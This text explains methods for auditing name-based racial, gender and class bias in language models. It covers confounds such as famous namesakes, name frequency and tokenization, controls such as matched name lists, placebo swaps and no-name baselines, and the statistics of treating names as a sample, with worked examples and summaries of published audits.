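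Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, found larger effects for politicians in 16 open models released between late 2023 and early 2025. They inserted the names of 984 politicians into sentences that already contained enough information for the right label, such as "conflict of interest". Donald Trump got the least favorable labels, which averaged 0.87 standard deviations below the mean for all politicians, while Joe Biden's averaged 0.37 above it.

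They also found signs that first names have an effect of their own. The pairs of politicians whom the models treated most alike usually shared a first name, even when they came from different countries, as with Brian Stanley of Ireland and Brian Burston of Australia. The researchers suggest that a model relies on the name when it has little information about the person. This effect differs from fame, but it means that adding a surname may not completely remove a first name's associations.

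Models do not always favor famous names. *Characterizing Bias* (2025), an audit in Chinese, checked whether fame had inflated the results of a task in which models chose one name from a list of 20. Baichuan-2, a Chinese model, chose each of two celebrities' names less than 1 percent of the time, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance, so fame had not inflated the results for these names. Fame could instead have lowered their rates, but two names are too few to tell.

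Less evidence exists about names that are also words. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, tested 12 models on real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, company, disease, mineral or bacterium. The models recognized these as people's names 20 to 40 percent less often than they did popular first names. For example, models took the surname Adomite for a substance, probably because of the mineral adamite. The researchers left out names that exactly match another word, such as Virginia, and wrote sentences that would make sense for either a person or a thing. An application that gives the name under "Applicant" leaves much less room for confusion, though the word's associations could still affect the model's response.

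### How one name changes a group average

Suppose a tester uses five names per group, and a model gives all ten the same hiring score of 70, except for one name in the first group that belongs to a notorious criminal and scores 60. The average for that group is

(70 + 70 + 70 + 70 + 60) / 5 = 68

The test shows a gap of 2 points, although the model treats the other nine names identically. A name that scores d points away from the rest of its group moves the average of n names by d/n. The same name would create a gap of 0.5 points with 20 names per group and 0.25 points with 40.

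The error can also hide bias. If the unusual name is Donald, which is on the white list, it lowers the average for the white names by 2 points and could cancel out a 2-point bias against the Black names.

Published name lists contain many candidates for such effects. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, the 40 Black women's names include Kenya, Valencia, Precious and Queen, the Black men's names include Shaquille and Roosevelt, and the white men's names include Chase, Grant and Hunter. With 40 names per group, no single name can affect the result much, but several together could. Association tests often use fewer names. *RPAM* (2026), which introduces a new measure of associations in language models, includes a race test with 16 Black names, including Kenya and Ebony.

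### Checking a list of names

Almost every common first name has some famous bearer, so removing every name shared with a public figure would leave few common names to test. A famous bearer matters only if that person dominates what the model has learned about the name. The next-word test is a good way to check this, and the tester should replace the name if the model puts most of its probability on one surname after a neutral opening.

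Another option is to ask the model which famous people share a name. The prompt in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) asks for up to four real, famous people with a given name or a very similar one. It was designed for guessing nationality but could also be used to screen a list of names. The answers need checking, because models sometimes say they recognize people who don't exist. In Wang and Song's tests, Gemini said it recognized 19.9 percent of the invented names, and GPT-5.6 Luna 14.5 percent.

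Replacing famous people's names with invented ones does not remove a model's responses to gender or origin, which are what a tester wants to measure. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, replaced 1,319 politicians' names with invented ones that suggested the same gender, age and country. The models' preference for left-leaning politicians largely disappeared, but the models still rated sentences slightly more positively with women's names than with men's, and less positively with Russian and other non-Western names.

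Adding a surname should also weaken the link to a famous person, but the surname can bring associations of its own. Washington, which many audits use to signal that someone is Black, is also the name of a president, a state and a capital city. Using several surnames and combining each with many first names is safer.

Wang and Song found that a one-sentence reminder that the person might share a name with a celebrity, but was not that celebrity, eliminated the effects of fame. A tester could add the reminder to every prompt. However, it also lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy at identifying gender from pronouns in the text, from 85.9 to 77.7 percent. It may therefore weaken the response to gender that the test is supposed to measure.

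To find names like Alice, a tester can have the model complete a neutral sentence many times for each name and measure the sentiment of the completions. They should delete the name before scoring the text, since sentiment classifiers react to names too. Negative sentiment does not always put a name at a disadvantage. For example, Nayeem and Rafiei counted the word "worried" as a sign of greater concern for a patient, which could lead to faster treatment.

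After the test, the tester can recalculate the gap with each name left out in turn. In the example with five names, dropping the name that scored 60 reduces the gap from 2 points to zero, while dropping any other name in its group increases it to 2.5. This works less well if two names have the same problem. With two scores of 60, the gap is 4 points, and dropping one of them reduces it only to 2.5.

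A name may score unusually low because the model recognizes it as Black more reliably than the other names, so dropping it could remove real evidence of bias. Testers should therefore exclude a name only for a reason that does not depend on its score, such as a famous bearer, and should report the gap both with and without that name.

### When correcting for sentiment removes the bias

It may seem simpler to keep all the names and subtract the effect of sentiment. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average sentiment of the two name groups in neutral prompts, and let k be the change in the model's output for each unit of sentiment. The adjusted gap is then

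G − k(s₁ − s₂)

This is only a sensible correction if the difference in sentiment has nothing to do with the target attribute. Suppose all the white names have a sentiment of 0.50 and a hiring score of 70. The Black names could have the same average sentiment and hiring score for two quite different reasons:

| | Sentiment of the five Black names | Hiring scores | Gap | Adjusted gap (k = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
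| One notorious bearer | four at 0.50, one at 0.00 | four at 70, one at 60 | −2 | 0 |
| Prejudice in the training text | all at 0.40 | all at 68 | −2 | 0 |

In the first case, the adjustment is correct, because the model treats every name alike except the one with the notorious bearer. In the second, the model gives all the Black names lower scores because the training text describes people with those names more negatively. That is one of the main ways a model could become biased, but the adjustment makes the model look unbiased. In an association test such as WEAT, the same difference in sentiment would be the evidence of bias.

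A tester can tell the two cases apart by leaving out one name at a time. The gap disappears without the notorious name in the first case, but stays at 2 points in the second whichever name the tester drops.

A more cautious adjustment would subtract only the difference between each name's sentiment and its group's average. These differences add up to zero within each group, so the adjustment could make the scores less scattered, but it could not change the gap between groups or remove a confound.

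As with class, whether to hold sentiment fixed depends on whether the tester wants the total or the direct effect of race.

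## Choosing names and comparison groups that isolate the attribute

A tester can control for many of these confounds before collecting answers, by choosing names carefully and adding comparisons in which race or gender stays the same. No single control removes every confound, and some weaken the signal the test depends on.

### Matching names on frequency and gender

*It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to match each man's name with a fixed woman's name, so that the two can be swapped in training text to reduce gender bias in word vectors. Matching on frequency alone would not work, because it could pair John, which is almost always a man's name, with Taylor, which both men and women have. Matching only on how strongly a name signals gender would not work either, because it could pair James with Sybil, which is far rarer.

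The researchers therefore matched names on both frequency and gender signal. They used US Social Security records, which show how many men and how many women have each first name. They plotted each name by its count for the gender that has it more often and its count for the other gender, so names close together on the plot are similar in both properties. They then paired the 2,500 most common men's names with the 2,500 most common women's names, minimizing the total distance between paired names.

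The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm, finds the pairing with the smallest total distance without trying every possibility. Giving each name its nearest available partner in turn can produce a larger total. Suppose John is at a distance of 1 from Mary and 2 from Linda, while Paul is at a distance of 2 from Mary and 6 from Linda. Pairing John with Mary first leaves Paul with Linda, for a total of 7, whereas pairing John with Linda and Paul with Mary gives 4.

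A tester could use the same method for name lists and also match on other properties, such as the number of tokens in each name. The matching with the best total can still include a few poor pairs, so it makes sense to drop pairs that are too far apart. For language models, the tester should also replace the birth counts with counts from a large collection of text, because men's names are overrepresented in writing relative to the population. Matching does not control for properties the tester leaves out, such as age or class.

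### Why race is harder to match

Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggested extending their method to race but expected that name pairs could be hard to find. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose 150,000 of a million babies are Black, and a tester wants a Black-associated name as common as a white-associated name given to 10,000 babies. For 90 percent of the babies with that name to be Black, 9,000 Black babies must have it. That is 6 percent of all Black babies, and hardly any name is that popular. If each name were given to only 500 babies, the share would be 0.3 percent.

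The tester can match the lists on frequency by choosing rarer white names, but then both lists are unusual and the results may not apply to people with common names. The tester can instead choose more common Black names, but white people also have many of these names, so they signal race weakly. Matching on class also weakens the signal, since Gaddis found that people are less likely to recognize names as Black when they come from better-educated Black families.

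Names that signal race weakly reduce the measured gap even if the model's response to race is unchanged. In the earlier salary example, Model B's gap fell from $500 to $300 when it recognized only 60 percent of the Black names.

Dividing each gap by the difference in recognition rates between the Black and white names gives $500 in both cases. This correction works only if the tester can measure what the model infers and the names affect the output only through inferred race. The weaker signal also makes the test less precise, so a tester needs about four times as much data to detect a gap half as large with the same confidence.

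Matching can also make the names less representative. If a model associates many Black names with poverty, a list of class-neutral Black names leaves out the applicants the model may treat worst. The matched list gives a better estimate of the direct effect of race, but a worse estimate of how the model treats Black applicants in general. A tester who wants to measure both needs a matched list and a representative one.

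### Names with measured perceptions

Testers can use published ratings to check what people associate with a name. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 American first names and 21 surnames, and ratings of 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 first names. The ratings of these characteristics varied widely even among names associated with the same race and gender, so two researchers who choose different Black women's names may be running quite different experiments. But the variation also makes it easier to find names from different groups with similar ratings.

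Matching names on every characteristic is still unrealistic. If two names had an 80 percent chance of being similar on each characteristic, and the characteristics were independent, only 0.3 percent of pairs would be similar on all 26. Real characteristics are correlated, so more pairs would match in practice, but a tester will usually have to focus on the few that matter most for the task. Perceived class is an obvious choice for a salary test, and perceived age for a medical one.

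Errors in the ratings can also make a match look better than it is. Suppose raters place the average Black name at 2 on a five-point class scale and the average white name at 4, and the tester selects names rated 3 from both groups. Some of these Black names got a 3 only because their raters happened to be generous, and some of the white names only because theirs were harsh. If 30 percent of the variation in ratings within each group is noise, the true averages of the selected names will be about 2.7 and 3.3, a difference of 0.6 points between lists that look perfectly matched. The tester can detect this by having new raters judge only the selected names.

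Since the models in the *AgentFairBench* survey disagreed about the status of the same names, the tester should collect the model's own ratings too.

### Crossing class with gender

Instead of holding class constant, a tester can vary it separately from gender. This requires four sets of names: higher-class men, lower-class men, higher-class women and lower-class women. Suppose a model gives them these average scores:

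| | Men | Women | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-class names | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| Lower-class names | 74 | 66 | 8 |
| Class gap | 6 | 12 | |

A tester who happened to compare higher-class men's names with lower-class women's names would find a 14-point gap and attribute all of it to gender. The crossed design shows that gender accounts for 2 to 8 points, depending on class.

*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) used this design with Chilean names. The study's 118 fictitious users gave their names and then asked three models, in Spanish, for advice in nine areas. Differences were mostly small and not statistically significant overall, but some were clearer for employment advice. GPT-4o mini used more positive language with higher-class users, by 0.48 standard deviations. Its sentences were also structurally more complex for higher-class men than for lower-class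 men (0.69 standard deviations), but the researchers found no significant difference among women, a pattern that a test of gender alone would have missed.

Qwen-2.5 used more positive language with lower-class users, while Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons across all topics, models and measures together, so some individual results may be due to chance.

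A test that crosses class with gender can still confound class with ethnicity or name frequency. The name María Quispe, for example, signals both ethnicity and class, and a name associated with the upper class may also be rare. Abeliuk and colleagues argue that names combine such signals in real life and that separating them would make the test less realistic. But they acknowledge that a test using only names cannot distinguish an effect of the group from an artifact of the names, and they recommend also varying what users directly state about themselves.

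### Stating class or education

A tester can also put the same information about class in every prompt, but Crabtree and colleagues found that people assigned Black names to a lower class even when they knew the person's education. Adding details also changes what the test measures. In the bicycle experiment, the racial gap almost disappeared once the prompt described the bicycle. This suggests that names matter less when a model has better information, but it is weak evidence of how the model behaves without that information.

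The reader also has to see the added information before reacting to the name. Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos (2024), in *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry*, show how this can fail in e-mail audits. Butler and Broockman had earlier e-mailed state legislators under Black and white names. They stated the sender's party in some of the e-mails to find out whether legislators were responding to race or to the party they assumed the sender supported. But a legislator sees the sender's name before opening the message and learns the party only after opening it.

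Suppose 10 percent of legislators open and answer e-mails from white senders but leave those from Black senders unopened because they assume these senders support the other party. All other legislators treat both groups alike. Response rates in the audit would differ by 10 percentage points, even though every e-mail states that the sender supports the legislator's own party. A researcher would wrongly conclude that assumptions about party cannot explain the gap.

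Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos propose signaling the sender's party in the subject line, for example by asking how to vote in that party's primary. Alternatively, researchers can design the e-mail so that legislators do not discriminate when deciding whether to open it, and signal both race and party in the body.

A language model that receives the whole prompt before answering does not have this problem. But an AI agent could have it if it sees a list of applicants' names and chooses which files to open. The tester would then need to include the information about class in the list too.

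### Placebo swaps

A placebo swap replaces a name with another from the same name group. The target attribute stays the same, so any change in the output must have another cause. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency medicine, changes both the patient's stated gender and first name in its main test. Its placebo version changes only the name, from Keisha to Aaliyah, another Black woman's name. If the main test changes the model's decisions more than the placebo does, general sensitivity to names does not fully explain the result.

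Another version changes "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male". This keeps the name constant, but the model might respond to the unusual pairing of name and gender rather than to the change in gender.

Placebo swaps need at least two names per group. Young and Matthews used two in their pain-management audit to separate the effects of individual names from the effect of the group. More names give a better estimate of how much names within a group normally differ.

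A paraphrase can also serve as a placebo. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer 14.1 percent of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9 percent figure alone would have been poor evidence that the model was responding to gender.

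Rerunning the same prompt is a weaker check than paraphrasing it because it measures only the randomness in a model's answers. In another medical experiment, Yang and colleagues changed patients' gender or the style of the text. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the change had a larger effect than rerunning the prompt, but in 12 of those 14 the effect was not clearly larger than that of paraphrasing. The two checks used different statistics, which may explain part of the difference in results.

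Counting changed answers can miss a bias because the count ignores direction. Suppose replacing a man's name with a woman's lowers every salary recommendation by $500, while a paraphrase raises half of them by $500 and lowers the other half by as much. Both edits change every recommendation by $500, but only the name change creates a gender gap. The tester should therefore compare average gaps as well as the number or size of changes. Yang and colleagues tested for direction in a task that involved guessing occupations from biographies, and found clear gender bias.

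*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) compares name swaps with 20 random word substitutions of the same length in tokens. A name swap "wins" if it changes the decision and at least one of the random substitutions does not. The researchers treat a win rate above 55 percent as evidence that the name matters. But a model that changed 30 percent of its decisions after name swaps and none after random substitutions would fall below this threshold, while a model that changed 60 percent after either could exceed it. Comparing the two rates of change directly would avoid this problem.

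An ordinary placebo swap also cannot detect a confound that all the names in a group share. If every Black name on the list is rare, replacing Keisha with Aaliyah does not show the effect of rarity, even if rarity causes the whole gap between Black and white names. A tester can check for this by comparing rare and common names within one group. Nayeem and Rafiei did the same for tokenization, using pairs of whole and split names.

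### A version with no name

Scoring the same applications without names shows whether a model favors one group or penalizes the other, which the gap between groups cannot show on its own. Suppose applications average 72 with white names and 70 with Black names. If they average 70 without names, the white names raised the score; if they average 72, the Black names lowered it.

*Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of GPT-4o-mini as a peer reviewer, includes such a baseline. The researchers varied the author's name, institution and field, and collected 80,000 reviews with names for each version of the instructions. They also collected 500 reviews without author information as the baseline.

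Comparing applications with and without a name measures the effect of adding the name, but the score without a name is not necessarily the one a fair model would give. The model may treat an unnamed engineer as a man, or treat a missing name as a sign that the application is incomplete.

### Stating race or gender outright

Stating a person's race or gender directly, instead of using a name, avoids differences between names in frequency, tokenization and association with famous people. However, a model may respond more cautiously to an explicit label than to a name. It may also infer poverty from the word "Black", so a label does not isolate the direct effect of race.

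Tests that add labels to a text also need a placebo word. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) compares the effects of adding "White", "Black" or the unrelated word "standing" to the same texts. In a selection task with five models, average F1 scores rose by 0.025 with "White" and 0.102 with "Black", but fell by 0.008 with "standing". The increases therefore do not come merely from adding a word. A model might still react to any mention of race, so comparing "Black" with "White" is more informative than comparing either with "standing".

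Yang and colleagues tested race, gender and age labels in Llama 3.1 using 70 scenarios that require a yes-or-no decision about a person. In the 70-billion-parameter version, changing a white man's stated race to Black increased the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent. Yet none of the 14 label changes they tried had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase that altered a similar number of tokens. These comparisons measured only the size of each effect, not its direction, so they do not rule out a consistent preference for Black people.

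Tonneau and colleagues found that race labels and names can lead to different conclusions about the same model. A tester who wants to know how a model treats people with certain names should therefore not rely on labels alone. Using both can help show whether a result depends on how the prompt signals race.

### Chilean surnames: association and decisions

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) combined several of these controls to test whether models that associate a surname with high status also favor people who have it. Surnames are a useful signal of class in Chile, where an earlier study of more than four million Santiago residents found that high-status surnames were concentrated in wealthy neighborhoods.

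The study used ten elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones with no particular class association. Elite surnames are often unusual, so comparing them only with common surnames would have confused the effects of status and rarity. Comparing them with the rare surnames as well helps separate the two. The study paired each surname with common Chilean first names, balanced across the groups.

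Eight models each received 1,032 prompts, for a total of 8,256 responses. To measure association, the researcher gave the models a surname and had them divide 100 probability points among levels of university prestige or types of secondary school. A name's association score was the average number of points the model gave to high-status outcomes.

The researcher wrote 192 profiles to measure decisions about university selection, hiring, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the models scored each one with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name. In smaller sets of prompts, the researcher used rare surnames, moved the name into the file's metadata, or removed the instructions on how to weigh the evidence. The researcher fixed the prompts, models and analysis before collecting the main results.

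Elite surnames received more high-status points than rare surnames in all eight models, by 7.85 to 61.85 points. They also received more than common surnames in every model, although the difference for GPT-5.4 Nano was not statistically significant. Rarity therefore does not explain the association. A surname's ethnic origin or link to a famous family, for example, could still contribute. A surname that is rare in the population may still be common in training text if it belongs to prominent politicians or business owners.

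Despite these associations, the models' decisions hardly differed between elite and common surnames:

| Model | Association: elite minus common (points) | Decision: elite minus common (standard deviations) | Equivalent within 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.10 | −0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.60 | +0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.75 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.80 | −0.049 | No |
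| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.85 | +0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.00 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.00 | +0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.00 | −0.034 | No |

The last column comes from an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, here 0.10 standard deviations in either direction. The test is more informative than finding no significant difference, which may only mean that the data are too noisy. GPT-5.4 Nano, for example, showed no significant difference, but its 95 percent interval ran from 6.9 points against elite names to 4.4 points in their favor. Gemini's interval ran only from −0.35 to 0.32. Llama's difference was statistically significant before correction for multiple tests, but it was small and close to the margin.

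Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.201 (p = 0.633). With so few models, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8. When each elite surname was matched with a common one, the correlation across the 80 combinations of name pair and model was only 0.065 (p = 0.565). But most of the decision effects were close to zero, so there was little variation for the associations to predict. The results for Gemini and Claude are more convincing, because both models had very strong associations but made almost identical decisions for the two groups.

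A model may also refuse to infer status from surnames it associates with status. When the models could answer that a surname was not enough information, GPT-5.4 Mini gave that answer every time, although it had shown a strong association when it had to choose. Gemini inferred status from every elite surname and from none of the others, but its decisions did not favor elite names.

Qwen 3.7 Max scored profiles lower with a name than without one, by 2.74 points for elite surnames, 3.28 for common ones and 5.81 for rare ones. Without the no-name version, comparing elite and common surnames would have shown a difference of only about half a point and suggested that names barely affected Qwen's scores. The larger drop for rare names might reflect a penalty for rarity, but that estimate is much less precise and comes from a smaller set of profiles.

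It is unclear why Qwen gave lower scores to the named profiles. Its scores also matched the evidence in the profiles less closely than any other model's did. For the other seven models, adding a name had no effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

The study provides good evidence that a strong association does not have to affect a decision, but it does not show that such associations are harmless. The profiles contained clear evidence about each person, which may have left little room for a surname to affect the decision. Removing the instructions on weighing that evidence did not produce a significant advantage for elite names after correction, but the evidence itself remained in the profiles. Abeliuk and colleagues studied employment advice, which gave the models more freedom, and found that GPT-4o mini responded differently to higher-class and lower-class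 Chilean names. The two studies used different models and measures, so the freedom of the task is only one possible explanation for the difference in results.

The researcher had also planned to repeat some prompts and test an English version if spending stayed below $6.75. The main experiment brought spending to $7.10, so the researcher did neither.

### Comparing the controls

| Control | Confound it addresses | Remaining weakness |
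|---|---|---|
| Matching on frequency and gender signal | Rare names in one group, ambiguous names in the other | Leaves age and class; good matches for race are scarce |
| Names with measured perceptions | Known differences in class, age and other traits | Ratings are noisy, and models may differ from people |
| Crossing class with gender | Class differences between men's and women's names | Class-coded names may also signal ethnicity or be rare |
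| Stating class or education | Some of what the reader infers about class from the name | Inferred class may still differ; extra detail changes the task |
| Rare names with no class association | Rarity mistaken for status | Names may still differ in origin or famous bearers |
| Placebo swap | Sensitivity to any change of name | Misses confounds that the whole group shares |
| Version with no name | A general effect of adding a name | A missing name is not neutral |
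| Stating race or gender outright | Frequency, tokenization and famous bearers | The model may be more guarded, and a label can still suggest class |

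## Estimating a group gap when individual names differ

Even carefully chosen name lists usually differ a little in frequency, number of tokens or perceived class. A tester can correct for these differences after collecting the scores, but the corrected gap still depends on which names are on the lists. With only a few names per group, the choice of names can be the largest source of uncertainty.

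### The gap and the mix of names

Suppose a model scores the same job application under ten names, five in group A and five in group B. Common names score 70 in group A and 69 in group B, while rare names score 64 and 63. Four of the five names in group A are common, but only one of the five in group B is. The group averages are:

A: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 64 = 68.8

B: 0.2 × 69 + 0.8 × 63 = 64.2

The raw gap is 4.6 points, but group A is only 1 point ahead among common names and among rare ones. The other 3.6 points come from the mix of names, because common names score 6 points higher than rare ones and their share is 60 percentage points higher in group A (0.6 × 6 = 3.6).

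To remove this part, the tester can calculate both averages with the same mix of common and rare names. If half the names in each group were common, the averages would be 67 and 66, and the gap would be 1. Any other shared mix gives the same gap, because group A's lead is the same at both levels of frequency. If group A instead led by 1 point among common names and 3 among rare ones, the adjusted gap would be 1.4 points with A's mix and 2.6 with B's. In that case it is better to report the gaps for common and rare names separately.

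This works well for one or two properties. An and Rudinger sorted their names in a similar way by race, gender and number of tokens. But four properties with three levels each would create 81 categories, and most of them would be empty on any realistic list of names.

### Adjusting with a regression

A regression can adjust for several properties at once by assuming that their effects add up:

score = β₀ + β₁ group + β₂ log₁₀(frequency) + β₃ tokens + β₄ class + error

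Here "group" is 1 for names in group A and 0 for names in group B. Software finds the coefficients that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Each coefficient describes names that differ in one property and are the same in the others:

- β₁ is the adjusted gap, the difference between a name in group A and a name in group B with the same frequency, number of tokens and perceived class.
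- β₂ is the change in score when a name is ten times as frequent. If the common names in the example occur 10,000 times and the rare ones 100 times, they are two factors of ten apart, so the 6-point difference makes β₂ equal to 3.
- β₃ is the change for each additional token. This treats the step from one token to two as equal to the step from two to three, which may be wrong. A term for whole or split names avoids the assumption.
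- β₄ is the change when the perceived class of a name rises by one point on the rating scale.

The equation uses the logarithm of frequency because 900 extra occurrences probably matter much more for a name that occurs 100 times than for one that occurs 100,000 times. With only group and frequency in the equation, β₁ is still 1 in the example.

### Where the adjustment fails

The adjustment needs both groups to include names of similar frequency. In the example, group A has only one rare name and group B has only one common name, so the whole correction depends on these two names. If A's rare name scored 58 instead of 64, perhaps because a notorious person has that name, the raw gap would fall from 4.6 to 3.4 points. The adjusted gap would fall from 1 to −2 and seem to show a preference for group B.

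When the two groups' name frequencies don't overlap, the regression has no names of similar frequency to compare, so it relies on the assumption that scores change with frequency along a straight line. Suppose the language model treats both groups alike, and frequency affects scores only for names that occur fewer than 1,000 times. Group A's names occur 10,000 and 100,000 times, and both score 70. Group B's occur 100 and 1,000 times and score 67 and 70. The best-fitting slope, shared by both groups, is 1.5 points for each factor of ten. Group A's names are on average two factors of ten more common, so the regression predicts that group A will lead by 3 points. The actual lead is 1.5, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the language model penalizes group A by 1.5 points. Plotting both groups' frequencies would reveal the problem, and the tester could then compare only names in any range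 the groups share.

When predictors such as frequency and tokenization are highly correlated, their separate effects are hard to estimate precisely. At BERT's correlation of 0.835, the standard error of each coefficient (the typical size of its chance error) is about 1.8 times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. A tester may then be able to tell that frequency and tokenization matter together, but not which of them does. This is a serious problem for a tester who wants to explain the gap, but less so for one who only wants to remove their combined effect from it. The adjusted gap itself becomes less precise when a predictor is correlated with group membership. In the example, that correlation is 0.6, which makes the standard error of the gap 25 percent larger, other things equal.

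Researchers usually have to estimate how often a name appears in a model's training text, because most developers do not publish that text. Bhetwal and colleagues used the number of babies given each name in their regression, and Nayeem and Rafiei used the number of Florida voters with each name. Adjusting for a noisy estimate removes only part of the confound. If 30 percent of the estimate's variation within each group is random error, the regression removes 70 percent of the 3.6 points in the example and leaves 1.08. The adjusted gap would then be 2.08 points, about twice its true size. The error may also differ between groups. For example, men's names are more common in text than in the population, so adjusting for population counts leaves some of the effect of frequency in the gap between men and women.

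If the model infers class from race, controlling for perceived class removes part of the effect of race, so β₁ is closer to the direct effect than to the total effect. Controlling for frequency can have a similar effect, to a lesser degree, because the distinctive names of a small group are almost bound to be rare. Testers can show how much these controls change the gap by reporting it with and without each one.

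Collecting more answers doesn't solve any of these problems, because frequency, tokens and class are properties of names. Ten names provide only ten data points for estimating five coefficients, however many times the model answers.

### Treating names as a sample

The fourth premise of a name-swap test is that the few names used represent the whole group. Psychologists make the same assumption when they show participants a few photographs of Black and white people and draw conclusions about Black and white people in general. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, argue that researchers should treat such photographs, like participants, as a sample. Analyses that ignore this can be badly biased. Wolsiefer makes the same point about tests of implicit attitudes, warning that significant results may not replicate with a different but comparable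 set of stimuli.

For names, the solution is a mixed-effects model, a regression in which some terms are random draws. A simple version is

score = μ + γ group + u + v + e

where γ is the gap between groups. Each name has its own u, which is how far it tends to score above or below its group's average, whatever the reason. Each prompt has its own v, because some résumés are better than others, and e is the randomness in a single answer. The model estimates how much u varies between names and includes this in the uncertainty about γ. A tester can also add terms for frequency, tokens and class to the same equation, and u then covers the differences between names that these do not explain.

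If every prompt appears under every name, the prompt effect v raises or lowers both groups equally and cancels out of the gap. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) similarly notes that differences between question categories add little uncertainty to comparisons between models if every model answers questions in every category. The effects of individual names do not cancel, because each name belongs to only one group.

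With n names per group and m answers per name, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √(2σᵤ²/n + 2σₑ²/(nm))

where σᵤ is the standard deviation between names of the same group and σₑ is the standard deviation between answers for the same name. Increasing m shrinks the second part toward zero but leaves the first part unchanged. With five names per group and σᵤ = 3, the first part is 2 × 9/5 = 3.6, so the standard error can never fall below √3.6, or about 1.9 points, however many prompts the tester runs.

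The following table shows the standard error in points if σₑ is 10:

| Names per group | 10 answers per name | 100 answers per name | 10,000 answers per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.76 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 20 | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

A test with 40 names per group and ten answers per name uses 800 answers in total, but its standard error is about half that of a test with five names per group and 100,000 answers.

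A tester who ignored the names and treated those 100,000 answers as independent would calculate a standard error of only 0.07. A gap of 2 points would then appear to be about 30 standard errors from zero, when it is really about one. With so few names, the 95 percent interval extends 2.3 standard errors in each direction, so a gap would have to exceed 4.4 points to be statistically significant.

The number of names also limits a test's power, its chance of detecting a real gap. If the true gap is 3 points and σᵤ is 3, a test with five names per group detects the gap at most 29 percent of the time, and a test with 20 names per group at most 87 percent. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli* shows more generally that when every participant responds to the same stimuli, adding participants raises power only up to a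 ceiling, which can be low if there are few stimuli.

If every name has the same number of answers, the tester can do without mixed-effects software by averaging the scores for each name and comparing the two sets of averages with an ordinary t-test. This gives practically the same result and makes it obvious how few names the comparison is based on.

The calculation assumes that the names are a random sample, which they rarely are. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues trained a classifier on names from North Carolina's voter file and kept the 20 pairs of first name and surname that most strongly predicted each combination of race and gender. A random term for names could show how much the results might change with other highly distinctive names, but not how the models treat Black applicants with ordinary names.

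### Names in published audits

Gaebler and colleagues tested eight models on 801 real applications for teaching jobs and found that most gave moderately higher ratings to women and to minority applicants. They clustered their standard errors by application, which accounts for repeated versions of the same application. They did not cluster by name, but this probably matters little here because, with 40 name pairs for each race, a standard deviation of 0.1 between names (in units of the overall standard deviation) would add a standard error of only about 0.02.

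Names matter more in *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), an audit of how models invest in startups. It used 248,400 calls but only 36 founder names, six for each of six origins. If each call counts as a separate observation, each run had more than a 99 percent chance of detecting a small effect. But Facchini treats the name as the unit of inference and acknowledges that there are too few names per origin. The main result, a preference for founders from elite universities, does not have this weakness because every name appeared with both elite and non-elite universities, so a name that a model favored raised both averages.

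*AgentFairBench* acknowledges that with five names per group, it cannot separate group effects from the effects of individual names. In the four hiring tests with significant results, white men's names scored lowest, and the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of the six groups was 1.44 to 2.67 points on a 100-point scale. If the scores of names within a group had a standard deviation of 1.3 to 2.4 points, gaps this large would be typical even if the models ignored race and gender.

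Vohra and Ravikiran included a random term for names, with five names for each combination of race and gender. Names barely differed, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.004 on a scale where 1 is the standard deviation of the scores, and leaving out any single name changed no main result by more than 0.02. But when they collected four times as much data on hiring, the model attributed so much variation to names that the interval for the gap became five times as wide. This can happen because each name belongs to only one race, which leaves only a few names for separating the effect of race from differences between names. Vohra and Ravikiran then dropped the random term, so strictly speaking, the new intervals apply only to the names they used.

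### Name-level results for human employers

The best evidence on whether names within a group differ comes from a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 companies, using 76 first names, 19 for each combination of race (Black or white) and gender. Half the names came from the 2004 résumé experiment and the rest mostly from North Carolina speeding tickets. For each added name, more than 90 percent of the people who had it were of the intended race. Employers contacted applicants with Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with white names.

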